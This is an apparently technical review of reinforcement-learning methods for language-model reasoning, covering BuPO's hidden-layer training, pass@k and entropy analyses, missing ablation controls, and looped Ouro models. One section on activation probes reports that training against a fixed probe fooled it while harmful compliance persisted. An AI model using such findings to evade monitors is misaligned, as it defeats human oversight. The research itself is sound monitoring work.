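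Higher entropy doesn't always help, because it matters where the variety is. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, split the entropy of a model's answers into three parts:

$$H = H_b(p) + p\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Here $H_b(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct, and the other two terms measure the variety among correct answers and among wrong answers. A model's entropy can therefore rise just because its wrong answers become more varied. In their experiments, adding an entropy bonus to GRPO kept entropy high but gave low coverage on the mathematics benchmarks.

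Yue and colleagues tested whether lower entropy explained the losses they saw. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the original model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's, so entropy was only part of the explanation. The same test for BuPO would need no retraining. One would raise or lower the temperature of the GRPO model until its entropy matched BuPO's, then compare the two curves again.

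### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K to remove lucky guesses. It uses the same estimator but counts an answer only if both the result and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. If 3 of 300 answers are right but only one has sound reasoning, the score at $k=256$ falls from 0.997 to 0.853, and if none does, it falls to zero.

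They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to check the reasoning behind each answer several times. Under ordinary pass@k, the original model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the reasoning check, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME24 and AIME25 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on MATH500 and AMC23, whose problems the original model could often solve within a few attempts, and there was none on Minerva.

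Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why rewards for final answers might improve reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers have sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning leads to the right result 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. With large groups, GRPO's average advantage is then about +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. Sound reasoning gets a higher advantage only on average, and only when it is more likely to reach the right result.

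Guessing probably doesn't fully explain the original models' strength at large $k$. Yue and colleagues checked reasoning by hand on the hardest AIME24 problems that each model solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the original model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The original models also caught up in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing. The hand checks cover very few problems, but Wen and colleagues' much larger evaluation relies on a model that can make mistakes.

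Such mistakes also add up over many attempts. If a model reaches the right result by luck 50 times, and the checker wrongly accepts 2% of flawed solutions, there is a 64% chance that the checker accepts at least one of these. Wen and colleagues reduce this risk by also reporting a strict version in which every check must approve the reasoning. However, the strict version can reject sound solutions that skip steps, which would lower the score of a model that writes tersely.

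For BuPO, a checker would only need to read the correct answers among the 300 already sampled for each problem. The most useful ones to check are on AIME problems with one to three correct answers, where a single judgment can change the pass@256 score the most. With so few per problem, people could check them by hand.

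## What goes wrong when a hidden layer is trained?

BuPO's gains all come from runs that stop training the hidden layer after 20 or 30 steps. Tan and colleagues also trained the layer for longer on Qwen3-4B. With 50 steps, the model finished with a lower score than it had before this training, and with 70 it lost most of its ability to solve competition problems.

### Thirty, fifty and seventy steps

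These runs all train layer 6 and differ only in how long IPA lasts before GRPO takes over. The scores are in percent:

| IPA steps | GRPO steps | AMC23 | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 (untrained) | 67.66 | 80.29 | 23.20 | 18.60 | 47.44 |
| 0 | 300 | 76.88 | 82.41 | 32.19 | 28.85 | 55.08 |
| 30 | 270 | 81.09 | 84.90 | 36.88 | 31.15 | 58.51 |
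| 50 | 250 | 62.66 | 79.00 | 14.17 | 12.60 | 42.11 |
| 70 | 230 | 14.14 | 25.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 9.89 |

The GRPO counts are based on the assumption that every run lasted 300 steps, as the main runs did. The pseudocode supports this, since it counts IPA steps toward a fixed total.

Each setting has only one score, but drops of 16 and 49 points are far too large to be noise. They also come quickly, because going from 30 to 50 steps adds only 2,560 questions to the first phase. The ablation has no setting in between, so the safe range on this model could end anywhere from 31 to 49 steps. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the right length may depend on the model. Training the wrong layer can also ruin a run, even when the first phase is short.

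Scores fall first on the hardest benchmarks. After 50 steps, the MATH500 score is only 1.3 points below the untrained model's, while the AIME24 score has dropped by about two fifths. This may be because harder problems need longer solutions, which leave more room for a fatal mistake. If the training added one such mistake every 5,000 tokens on average, it would ruin about 10% of 500-token answers but about 55% of 4,000-token answers.

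### Could later training repair the damage?

After the 50-step phase, 250 steps of GRPO did not undo the damage, and the model finished 5.3 points below where it started. By comparison, 300 steps of GRPO starting from the undamaged model add 7.6 points.

The final scores aren't enough to tell whether a longer second phase would work, because that depends on how the score changed after the switch from IPA to GRPO. The 70-step model finished at 9.89%, which would be a partial recovery if it scored close to zero when IPA stopped, but would mean GRPO made it worse if it scored 30% at that point.

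A badly damaged model also gives GRPO little signal to learn from, because most groups of eight answers may contain no correct one. But a low starting score can't be the only obstacle, since GRPO raised OctoThinker-3B from 5.26% to 46.07% on MATH500. The 70-step version of Qwen3-4B reached only 25.20%, even though the original Qwen3-4B was much stronger than OctoThinker-3B. Perhaps GRPO mostly brought out skills that OctoThinker-3B already had, while the long IPA phase destroyed some of Qwen3-4B's.

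Short phases of hidden-layer training don't seem to do lasting damage to this model. Runs that trained layer 26 or layer 35 for thirty steps, followed by GRPO, also ended at about 58%.

### Training with IPA alone

Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with IPA without ever switching to GRPO, and tracked the reward, answer length and the entropy of the final policy. When they trained layer 35, the model began to repeat itself and write very long answers. When they trained layer 26, the entropy became unstable. Training layer 6 was steadier, but the final policy eventually collapsed.

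The objective does little to discourage long, repetitive answers. An answer that reaches the 7,168-token limit without giving a result counts as wrong, but the objective divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 717 tokens. GRPO also divides by length, but it at least applies the penalty to the policy that writes the repetitions.

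As IPA continues, the perplexity of the final policy rises. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the text's tokens. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4.

The meaning of a rise in perplexity depends on the text used to measure it. A rise on a fixed set of good solutions would show that the model had become worse at predicting them. If the text is answers the model sampled at temperature 1.0, the logarithm of the perplexity estimates the model's entropy, so a rise would only mean that its output had become more random.

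Tan and colleagues also report growing KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and increases as they differ. They interpret this as the trained layer and the later layers drifting apart. The result is somewhat surprising, because IPA's imitation term pulls the layer's readout toward the final policy on answers that are likely to succeed. Either that pull is too weak to offset the pushes from failed answers, or the final policy is changing faster than the layer can follow.

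An earlier version of the paper includes a more favorable measurement, which compares layer 6's hidden states with those of higher layers during IPA. Tan and colleagues conclude from it that layer 6 starts to capture high-level reasoning information early, and they think this is why a short phase helps.

### Why the final policy might collapse

The lower accuracy and rising perplexity are measurements, and it follows from the gradient that the upper layers stay fixed during IPA. Any explanation of how this leads to collapse is an inference, because no published experiment seems to separate the possible causes.

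The most natural explanation is that pre-training adjusted the upper layers to the hidden states that layer 6 used to produce, and IPA moves those states toward the coordinates of the unembedding matrix. If layer 6 now contains part of a prediction that layers 7 to 36 normally build, those layers may add it a second time or respond to the unfamiliar input in some other way. IPA has no loss on the final output, so these layers receive no gradient to correct the mismatch.

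IPA also doesn't protect information in layer 6 that later layers need but the readout doesn't show. A few dozen training steps might disturb this information only slightly, while 70 might erase enough of it to break long calculations. This would fit the early losses on AIME, but those losses have other explanations.

The length of the hidden state could also matter, because IPA can make the unnormalized readout more confident just by lengthening the hidden state. The modules above take a normalized copy as input, so they would keep adding vectors of the same size to a longer hidden state.

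In the three-token example from earlier, the hidden state is $(1,0)$, which favors A, and the layers above add $(-1,\ 2.08)$, which makes B the final choice with probability 0.80. If IPA doubled the hidden state to $(2,0)$, the sum would be $(1,\ 2.08)$ and B's probability would fall to 0.72. With a hidden state of $(5,0)$, the sum would be $(4,\ 2.08)$, and A would win with probability 0.87. The layer's early guess would have drowned out the correction. (These figures again ignore the final normalization, which would make the probabilities less extreme but keep the same winner.)

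Length may not be the main problem, for two reasons. Wrong answers push the hidden state in the opposite direction, so it may not get longer overall. Also, BuPO scored lower when Tan and colleagues included the normalization, which largely removes the incentive to lengthen the vector. But that test used BuPO's short phase, and lengthening might matter only in longer phases.

The runs with IPA alone do not fit well with any explanation based on frozen upper layers. Training layer 35 produced repetition and very long answers even though it leaves only one layer frozen, while training layer 6 leaves thirty frozen and was steadier. The norm of the hidden states may explain this. In Qwen3-4B it is about ninety times larger at the last layer than at the first, so a change at layer 6 makes up only a tiny part of the final hidden state unless the layers above amplify it. A change at layer 35 reaches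 the output almost directly. If that is right, the damage could build up slowly when layer 6 is trained and quickly when layer 35 is trained, for partly different reasons.

Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the mismatch between the policy that generates the answers and the one that IPA trains. The importance ratio doesn't correct for this mismatch, but training can be stable without such a correction. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that GRPO became unstable without the ratio's correction and the clip, but that a simple gate based on each token's likelihood restored stability without the ratio, with a negligible drop in peak reward. In those experiments, however, the policy being trained also generated the answers, apart from small differences between updates, whereas layer 6 and the final policy differ much more.

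The result suggests that a limit in the right place might be enough. A penalty on changes to the final policy would provide the limit that IPA's clip lacks. It would also send a gradient to the upper layers, so they could adapt.

A different kind of hidden-state training already uses such a penalty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models on a score computed from their hidden states, and adds a KL penalty that keeps their output close to the original model's on ordinary instructions. The trained models' scores on general tests stayed close to the original's throughout training. Even with the penalty, many responses to harmful requests turned into disrupted text.

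Finding out where the damage is would require little compute. One could take Qwen3-4B after 50 IPA steps, before any GRPO, and restore either the original unembedding matrix or the original layers 1 to 6. If restoring the matrix recovered accuracy, the changes to the hidden states would be mostly harmless. Qwen3-4B also uses this matrix for its input embeddings, so the test would be worth repeating on Qwen3-8B, where the two matrices are separate.

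### Do tools that read hidden states still work?

Besides the logit lens, researchers use probes, small classifiers that detect a property in the hidden states, such as whether a request is harmful. Some developers want to use probes to monitor deployed models.

IPA optimizes the same kind of readout that the logit lens displays. If layer 6 ranks the right token first after training, this may only show that the objective worked, so it would be weaker evidence of how the model reaches its answer than the same result before training. The same updates also change the unembedding matrix, so the readout can improve even if the hidden state carries no additional information.

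The closest direct measurements come from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which trains models to avoid hidden states that a probe classifies as harmful or dishonest. When the harmfulness probe stayed fixed, the probe loss fell to zero because the models' hidden states changed enough that the probe no longer classified them as harmful, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmful compliance fell substantially, and a similar method raised Qwen3-14B's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

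New probes fitted after this training worked almost as well as probes on the original models. Given one harmful and one benign example, they ranked the pair correctly 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 88% to 89% before. For dishonesty, the figure stayed at 98% to 99%. So training on hidden states can fool an existing probe without removing the information a new probe needs.

Existing probes can also lose accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes for four safety-related properties in two models, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In 43% of cases, the probe's ranking accuracy dropped by at least 5 percentage points. Probes for private information were the most fragile. Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the information had moved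 rather than disappeared.

Reinforcement learning on the final output may disturb hidden states less in some cases. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a preliminary check of models trained this way. Their hidden states were almost identical to the original models' (cosine similarity of 0.9998 or higher), and the old probes worked as well as before. The paper cautions that these models had barely changed, so the results don't show how reinforcement learning affects models in general.

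None of these studies tests a model trained with IPA or BuPO, and Tan and colleagues don't test probes on theirs. A direct test would fit probes to the original Qwen3-4B, then apply them and fit new ones both after the IPA phase and at the end of the run. It should compare the results with those from a GRPO-only model, because some of the old probes might fail there too.

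## Is the hidden-layer objective the cause of the gain?

BuPO's first phase changes several things besides the objective, and any of them could produce its lead over GRPO. Tan and colleagues ran two controls to separate these effects. One of them, which uses no hidden-layer loss, achieves almost nine tenths of that lead on Qwen3-4B but does worse than ordinary GRPO on OctoThinker-3B. The paper doesn't include the experiments that would best settle the question.

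### What the first phase changes

Layers 7 to 36 of Qwen3-4B stay frozen for the first 30 steps, so they train for 270 steps instead of the 300 they get under GRPO. The delay could help because the lower layers train first, or because the upper layers change slightly less and keep more of what they learned in pre-training.

IPA doesn't give the lower layers more steps than GRPO does, and each step is probably about as large, because Tan and colleagues use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If IPA's gradients were ten times larger than GRPO's, AdamW would remove most of the difference. IPA could still move the lower layers further if its gradients were more consistent in direction, because steps in varying directions partly cancel.

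More exploration could also explain the gain. BuPO raises the entropy of the final policy early in training, so the eight answers to a question vary more. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a question 95% of the time, about 34% of its groups are mixed. If more varied output lowers the success rate to 90%, the share rises to about 57%.

The hidden-layer loss itself could also help, as Tan and colleagues believe. Even then, the useful part might be IPA's imitation component instead of the reward.

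### Slower upper layers and frozen lower layers

Both controls use the ordinary GRPO loss on the final policy. One freezes every layer up to and including the one that BuPO would train. The other leaves those layers alone and gives the layers above them a learning rate ten times smaller. These are the averages over the four mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-3B |
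| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 55.08 | 18.58 |
| GRPO, lower layers frozen | 55.65 | 17.70 |
| GRPO, upper layers at a tenth of the learning rate | 58.12 | 17.95 |
| BuPO | 58.51 | 19.59 |

On Qwen3-4B, slowing the upper layers raises GRPO's score by 3.04 points, which is 89% of BuPO's gain over GRPO. This control matches BuPO on AIME24 and scores less than one point lower on each of the other benchmarks.

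The remaining 0.39 points could easily be due to chance. Tan and colleagues report no spread for the controls, only for BuPO and GRPO. Across three seeds on this model, the standard deviations on the four benchmarks range from 0.11 to 0.63 points for BuPO and from 0.36 to 1.93 for GRPO. If the benchmarks vary independently, the standard deviation of the four-benchmark average is about 0.2 points for BuPO and 0.5 for GRPO. A control that varied as much as GRPO would often differ from BuPO by 0.39 points in a single run. If both scores were averages of three runs, the gap would still be only a little over one standard error.

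Tan and colleagues conclude that changing the learning rates isn't enough to match BuPO, but their Qwen3-4B figures don't support this. On that model, the final-layer reward alone can produce most of the improvement.

The results on OctoThinker-3B are better evidence that the hidden-layer objective causes the gain. The control scores 1.64 points below BuPO, and most of the difference comes from MATH500 (44.80% against 49.79%). That 5-point gap is large compared with the seed-to-seed standard deviations of 0.17 for BuPO and 0.31 for GRPO. But BuPO targets layer 26 or 27 of 28 in this model, so the control slows only one or two layers. It rules out slower training of those layers as the explanation for this model's gain, but little else.

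The paper also doesn't specify how long either restriction lasted. If the smaller learning rate applied for all 300 steps, the upper layers of Qwen3-4B got the equivalent of roughly 30 full-rate steps, compared with 270 under BuPO, and the two methods reached nearly the same score despite that difference. If it applied only for the first 30 steps, the control was much closer to BuPO's schedule, and its result is stronger evidence that the schedule matters more than the loss.

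The frozen-layer control is less informative because it is nearly the reverse of BuPO's first phase. The control trains the upper layers and freezes the lower ones, so it can't show whether extra emphasis on the lower layers helps. It does show that freezing part of the network isn't enough by itself to match BuPO. It also shows that GRPO's own gain on Qwen3-4B doesn't depend on changing layers 1 to 6, since the model scores 55.65% with those layers frozen.

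### Two BuPO runs that work as controls

When BuPO targets a layer near the top, its first phase trains almost the whole network, much as GRPO does. In that case, which layers are trained can't explain much of any gain.

On Qwen3-4B, BuPO with layer 35 as its target scored 58.34%, which is 3.26 points above GRPO. Only layer 36's weights stay fixed during the first phase of that run, so the lower layers get practically no head start. The gain on this model therefore does not require a head start for the lower layers.

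The results on OctoThinker-8B are probably the best evidence that the hidden-layer loss causes the gain. BuPO trains 31 of the model's 32 layers in the first phase, which lasts 20 of the 300 steps, and it beats GRPO by 3.68 points, or by 3.62 in the runs with three seeds. Freezing one layer for 20 steps seems unlikely to produce a gain that large, so the different loss during those steps is the more plausible cause. But Reinforce++ closes 63% of the gap between GRPO and BuPO with an ordinary final-layer loss.

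Oddly, three different changes to training on Qwen3-4B all lead to about 58%: using a hidden-layer loss at layer 6, using one at layer 35, and training the upper layers more slowly with no hidden-layer loss. Each weakens or delays the ordinary training of the final policy. Perhaps the shared hyperparameters are slightly too aggressive for GRPO on this model, and softening them in almost any way helps. Running GRPO with a smaller learning rate in every layer, or raising the rate gradually over the first 30 steps, would test this. It can't be the explanation on every model, because on Qwen3-8B two of the three BuPO target layers gave a lower score than GRPO.

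### The missing controls

Four more runs on Qwen3-4B would distinguish between most of the remaining explanations. Like BuPO, each would change only the first 30 steps and then continue with ordinary GRPO.

The most useful run would apply the ordinary final-layer loss but update only layers 1 to 6 and the unembedding matrix. It would update the same weights for the same number of steps as BuPO, so only the loss would differ. The gradient would pass back through layers 7 to 36, which IPA skips. If this run also reached about 58.5%, the order of training would explain the gain and the hidden-layer readout would be unnecessary. If it stayed near 55%, the readout loss would have an effect that the schedule can't produce. We would learn little from the same test on the OctoThinker models, because it would be almost identical to GRPO.

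To find out whether the reward matters, one could train layer 6's readout to match the final policy on the same answers, ignoring their grades. This is distillation, which keeps the imitation component of IPA and removes the reward. If it performed as well as BuPO, the benefit would probably come from moving layer 6's hidden states into the coordinates of the unembedding matrix. However, much of the imitation in IPA cancels between correct and wrong answers, while distillation always pushes in the same direction, so thirty steps of distillation could change the model far more than thirty steps of IPA. A fairer test would stop distillation once layer 6's hidden states had moved as far as they do under IPA.

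A harsher test would be to assign grades by coin flip during the first phase. The grades would have no relation to the answers, so both the reward term and the imitation term would average zero on the first update of each batch, leaving only noise and any bias the clip introduces on later updates. If BuPO still gained 3 points, the gain wouldn't depend on grading answers correctly. This is possible with Qwen models, since Wu and colleagues found that random rewards alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score.

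The training runs were also short, and according to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short runs mainly make a model's answers easier for the grader to extract. The study tracked individual features in the hidden states, and those that grew with the reward mostly responded to formatting, such as newlines, section headings and the boundaries between reasoning steps. One feature that responds to paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward.

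BuPO's lead could come partly from better formatting, which regrading the answers with a more lenient program would reveal. This seems less likely on Qwen3-4B, which already solves 80% of MATH500 before training and so must already format most answers acceptably. The OctoThinker models start below 10%, so they have much more room for such gains. But models trained with GRPO also have 300 steps to learn the same format, so formatting would have to improve faster or further under BuPO to explain a difference at the end.

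The last missing run is GRPO with matched entropy. It would add an entropy bonus and adjust its weight at every step so that the final policy's entropy followed the curve from the BuPO run. If the scores then matched, exploration would explain the gain, and there are simpler ways to increase exploration than training a hidden layer. If they didn't match, the result would be harder to interpret, because an entropy bonus spreads probability over all tokens, while BuPO may add variety only at certain points in an answer. It would also help to record how many groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. If exploration is the cause, BuPO should produce more of these mixed groups than plain GRPO.

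The four controls would require little compute by the standards of the field. With three seeds each and 13.2 hours per run, they would take just under a week on the eight-GPU machine that Tan and colleagues used.

### Where ordinary reinforcement learning acts

Other researchers have asked which layers matter when the loss stays at the top. The most direct study is by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*. They trained one layer at a time, with the rest of the network frozen, and compared the result with training everything. Writing $S_0$ for the score before training, $S_{\text{full}}$ for the score after training all layers and $S_l$ for the score after training only layer $l$, their "layer contribution" is

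$$C_l = \frac{S_l - S_0}{S_{\text{full}} - S_0}.$$

If full training raises a score from 40% to 60% and training only one layer raises it to 58%, that layer's contribution is 0.9. The contributions of different layers don't have to add up to 1, because each is measured in a separate run. Several layers can each be enough to produce the gain on their own, even if no particular one is needed.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments cover seven Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, three algorithms (GRPO and two related methods, Dr. GRPO and GiGPO), and tasks in mathematics, programming and decision-making by agents. They found that training a single layer could recover most of the gain from full training, and sometimes exceed it. The best layers were in the middle of the network, and those near the input and output contributed substantially less. The ranking of layers stayed similar across models, tasks and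 algorithms.

BuPO's frozen-layer control allows a rough version of the same calculation for a group of layers. On Qwen3-4B, training only layers 7 to 36 recovers 107% of GRPO's gain, which fits the view that the lowest layers contribute little. OctoThinker-3B fits that view less well, because it recovers 95% of GRPO's gain with only its top one or two layers trainable. This may be because OctoThinker-3B is a Llama-based model that starts from a very low baseline. Much of its improvement could come from learning when to stop and how to present an answer, which the top layers may be able to control. The embedding matrix may also have remained trainable.

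*Label-free steering* (2026) offers one reason why some layers are easier to train than others. It compares nine layers by training only their bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. Each layer had 3,584 trainable numbers. The squared length of the reinforcement learning gradient on those numbers, measured on 16 problems before training, predicted the ranking of the final accuracies with a rank correlation of 0.917. A similar measurement would show, with little compute, how much signal from the final-layer loss reaches layers 1 to 6 of Qwen3-4B, though a result for bias terms may not carry over to all of a layer's weights.

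*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that GRPO also reorganized the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B most near the middle, around layer 12, while the early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. But this pattern may not be specific to training with rewards. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that updating only the middle layers, between 20% and 80% of the way up, beat standard LoRA in supervised training too, by up to 10.2% on a set of school mathematics problems.

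For models that take images as well as text, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, place the gains somewhat higher, in the middle and late thirds of the network. They copied groups of layers from models trained with reinforcement learning into versions with only supervised training. Copying the middle and late thirds together improved both text-only reasoning and the use of visual information in all three training recipes they tested. No other combination did this consistently. In one recipe, though, copying only the early third raised the reasoning score by 19 points, well above the fully trained model's score.

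Their freezing experiment is weaker evidence than they suggest. Li and colleagues write that gains disappear when the late layers can't change, but their scores show something milder:

| Training | Reasoning | Use of visual information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised only | 26 | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning, all layers | 34 | 29 |
| Early third frozen | 36 | 31 |
| Middle third frozen | 38 | 29 |
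| Late third frozen | 34 | 27 |

The model keeps its whole gain in reasoning and most of its gain in using visual information when the late third of the network is frozen. Freezing the middle third gives the highest reasoning score. The scores are whole percentages, which suggests tests of around 100 questions, and differences of 2 to 4 points could then easily be due to chance. The table is better evidence that reinforcement learning can improve the model with almost any third frozen than that the gains depend on a particular third.

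### Does layer 6 fit this evidence?

Layer 6 of 36 is a sixth of the way up, below the region where Zhang and colleagues find the largest contributions. Their finding doesn't necessarily conflict with BuPO, because their experiments vary which weights can change but always keep the loss at the top, while BuPO also moves the loss. A layer might contribute little under the ordinary loss because changing it would help little, or because the ordinary loss trains it poorly. In the second case, a loss attached nearby could help.

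Where the weights change can also differ from where the model's behavior changes. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, show this in robot models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. One part of their main model processes images and language, and another, with 18 layers, produces the actions. They trained a single layer at a time with a loss on the final actions. The loss was supervised, but it used actions that a reward-guided system had collected. On five simulated tasks, training any one of several layers in the upper part of the action network worked about as well as training the full model.

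In one of these tasks, Jia and colleagues found that attention also shifted from language to actions in the frozen layers above the trained one, even though those layers' weights had not changed. The frozen layers above layer 6 must also respond to IPA in some way, so measuring changes in Qwen3-4B's middle layers after the first phase wouldn't mean that those layers had learned anything.

A layer can be essential to a model's reasoning whether or not it is a good place to train. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removed one layer at a time and found that mathematics scores fell sharply without layer 23 in a Qwen model and without layer 15 or 18 in a Llama model. The same layers were critical before and after training, including reinforcement learning.

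BuPO is compatible with the single-layer results because the middle layers keep their weights for only 30 steps and can then change during 270 steps of ordinary GRPO. The learning-rate control is harder to reconcile with those results. It cuts the learning rate of all of Qwen3-4B's middle layers tenfold and still beats GRPO by 3 points, which is surprising if most of the learning happens in those layers. Either small changes to the middle layers are enough, or the lower rate applied for only part of the run.

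The single-layer results also don't imply that BuPO should apply its loss at a middle layer. When Tan and colleagues tried layer 21 of 36 on Qwen3-8B, the model finished 10.7 points below GRPO. Changing a middle layer's weights may work well because many later layers can use its output, but training the layer's readout to predict the next token could interfere with the information those later layers use.

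## Does the idea work better in models that loop?

BuPO's objective has two problems in an ordinary transformer. Pre-training never required the middle layers to predict tokens, and the layers above the chosen one can't adapt while its readout changes. A looped model can avoid both problems, because its developers can train a readout after every pass and all the passes share the same weights. Rewarding these readouts has produced larger gains than BuPO. But much of the largest gain comes from shorter answers that fit within tight token limits, and the same method lowered accuracy in a later experiment that allowed much longer answers.

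### How Ouro loops

Most of this work uses Ouro, a family of looped models introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger one has 2.6 billion in 48. To produce a token, Ouro runs all its layers, feeds the result back into the first layer and repeats, for up to four passes. With four passes, the larger model does as much computation as a 192-layer network but has only 48 layers of weights.

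After each pass $d$, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into a readout, $\pi^{(d)}$. A small learned gate also takes the hidden state and outputs a probability $g_d$ of stopping there. The chance that the model stops after exactly $d$ passes is

$$e_d = g_d \prod_{j<d} (1-g_j),$$

and the last pass takes whatever probability remains. If the first three gates output 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the four exit probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. In use, the model stops once their running total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it would stop after the third pass.

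Pre-training scores every readout on the next token and weights each score by its exit probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{d=1}^{4} e_d \log \pi^{(d)}(\text{next token}) \;-\; \beta H(e).$$

The entropy term $H(e)$ keeps the exit probabilities spread out. Without it, the gate would give later passes more weight because they predict better. The extra training would improve them further, until the gate always selected the last pass.

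This is the main difference from an ordinary transformer, where only the last layer's readout gets such training. Zhu and colleagues measured how well the model does when it always stops after a given number of passes. These are the scores in percent for the smaller base model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and for the larger "Thinking" model, which has had further supervised training on worked solutions, on AIME24:

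| Passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (Ouro-1.4B) | 41.21 | 60.43 | 66.71 | 67.45 | 64.49 |
| AIME24 (Ouro-2.6B-Thinking) | 3.00 | 52.00 | 70.33 | 64.70 | 39.00 |

The readout can generate long, often correct solutions by the second pass but almost never after only one, so the earliest readout is a weak policy even in models that loop.

Because the passes share weights, a loss on the first pass updates all 24 or 48 layers and therefore changes the later passes too. An update that improves the first pass's prediction can make the fourth pass worse.

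Zhu and colleagues had tried ordinary reinforcement learning on Ouro's Thinking models, using GRPO and a variant called DAPO, with no significant gain. In one attempt they always ran four passes, and training went normally but didn't improve the scores. In another they simulated early stopping by computing the loss at an earlier pass than the one used to generate the answers, which didn't help either. They suspect that small models have little left to gain after so much supervised training.

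### RLTT: one reward for all four passes

Williams and Tureci think the problem is that GRPO rewards only the last pass. Their method, RLTT (Reward Latent Thought Trajectories), which they presented at ICML 2026, replaces the log-probability of each token with a weighted sum over the passes:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{RLTT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat A_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\sum_{d=1}^{4}\omega_d \log \pi^{(d)}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{(4)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

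The weights $\omega_d$ sum to 1, and the advantages are the same as in GRPO. The KL term penalizes the last pass's readout for moving away from the original model's, a safeguard that IPA doesn't have. RLTT also applies its objective throughout training, not only at the start as BuPO does.

Suppose the four readouts give a token in a correct answer probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, so with equal weights of 0.25, RLTT directly pushes the four logits by 0.225, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.05 times the advantage. GRPO would directly push only the last logit, by 0.2 times the advantage. RLTT pushes hardest on the passes that gave the token the lowest probability, which are usually the early ones.

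The final pass generates all the answers, so the first three readouts are trained on another policy's text, as layer 6 is in IPA. The same split into reward and imitation components applies to them. Only the last term of the sum is an ordinary policy gradient.

Williams and Tureci tried three ways of setting the weights:

- The exit probabilities from Ouro's gate, which they use in their main experiments.
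- Weights that grow with depth, $\omega_d \propto d^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, these are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.
- Equal weights.

The choice made little difference in mathematics. On the larger model, MATH-500 scores ranged from 85.0% to 86.8%, and AIME24 scores from 9 to 11 problems out of 30. Williams and Tureci conclude that rewarding all the passes matters more than how the reward is divided. A useful further test would be to raise $\alpha$, for example to 10, which would give the last pass about 95% of the weight. If the model still did well, the early passes would need little direct reward.

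### Gains over GRPO

Williams and Tureci trained both Thinking models for 140 steps on the MATH training problems, with 32 questions per step, eight answers per question and at most 2,048 tokens per answer. They then tested each model once per problem, always taking the most likely token. BeyondAIME is a harder set of competition problems, and GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. The scores are in percent:

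| Model | MATH-500 | AIME24 | AIME26 | BeyondAIME | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 73.2 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 90.7 |
| with GRPO | 77.4 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 6.0 | 91.7 |
| with RLTT | 81.2 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 90.3 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 75.6 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 93.6 |
| with GRPO | 79.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 6.0 | 93.9 |
| with RLTT | 86.0 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 16.0 | 94.0 |

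RLTT beat GRPO by an average of 4.3 points across these five benchmarks on the smaller model and 8.7 points on the larger one. It also improved the average over four benchmarks outside mathematics by 5.3 and 6.6 points, respectively.

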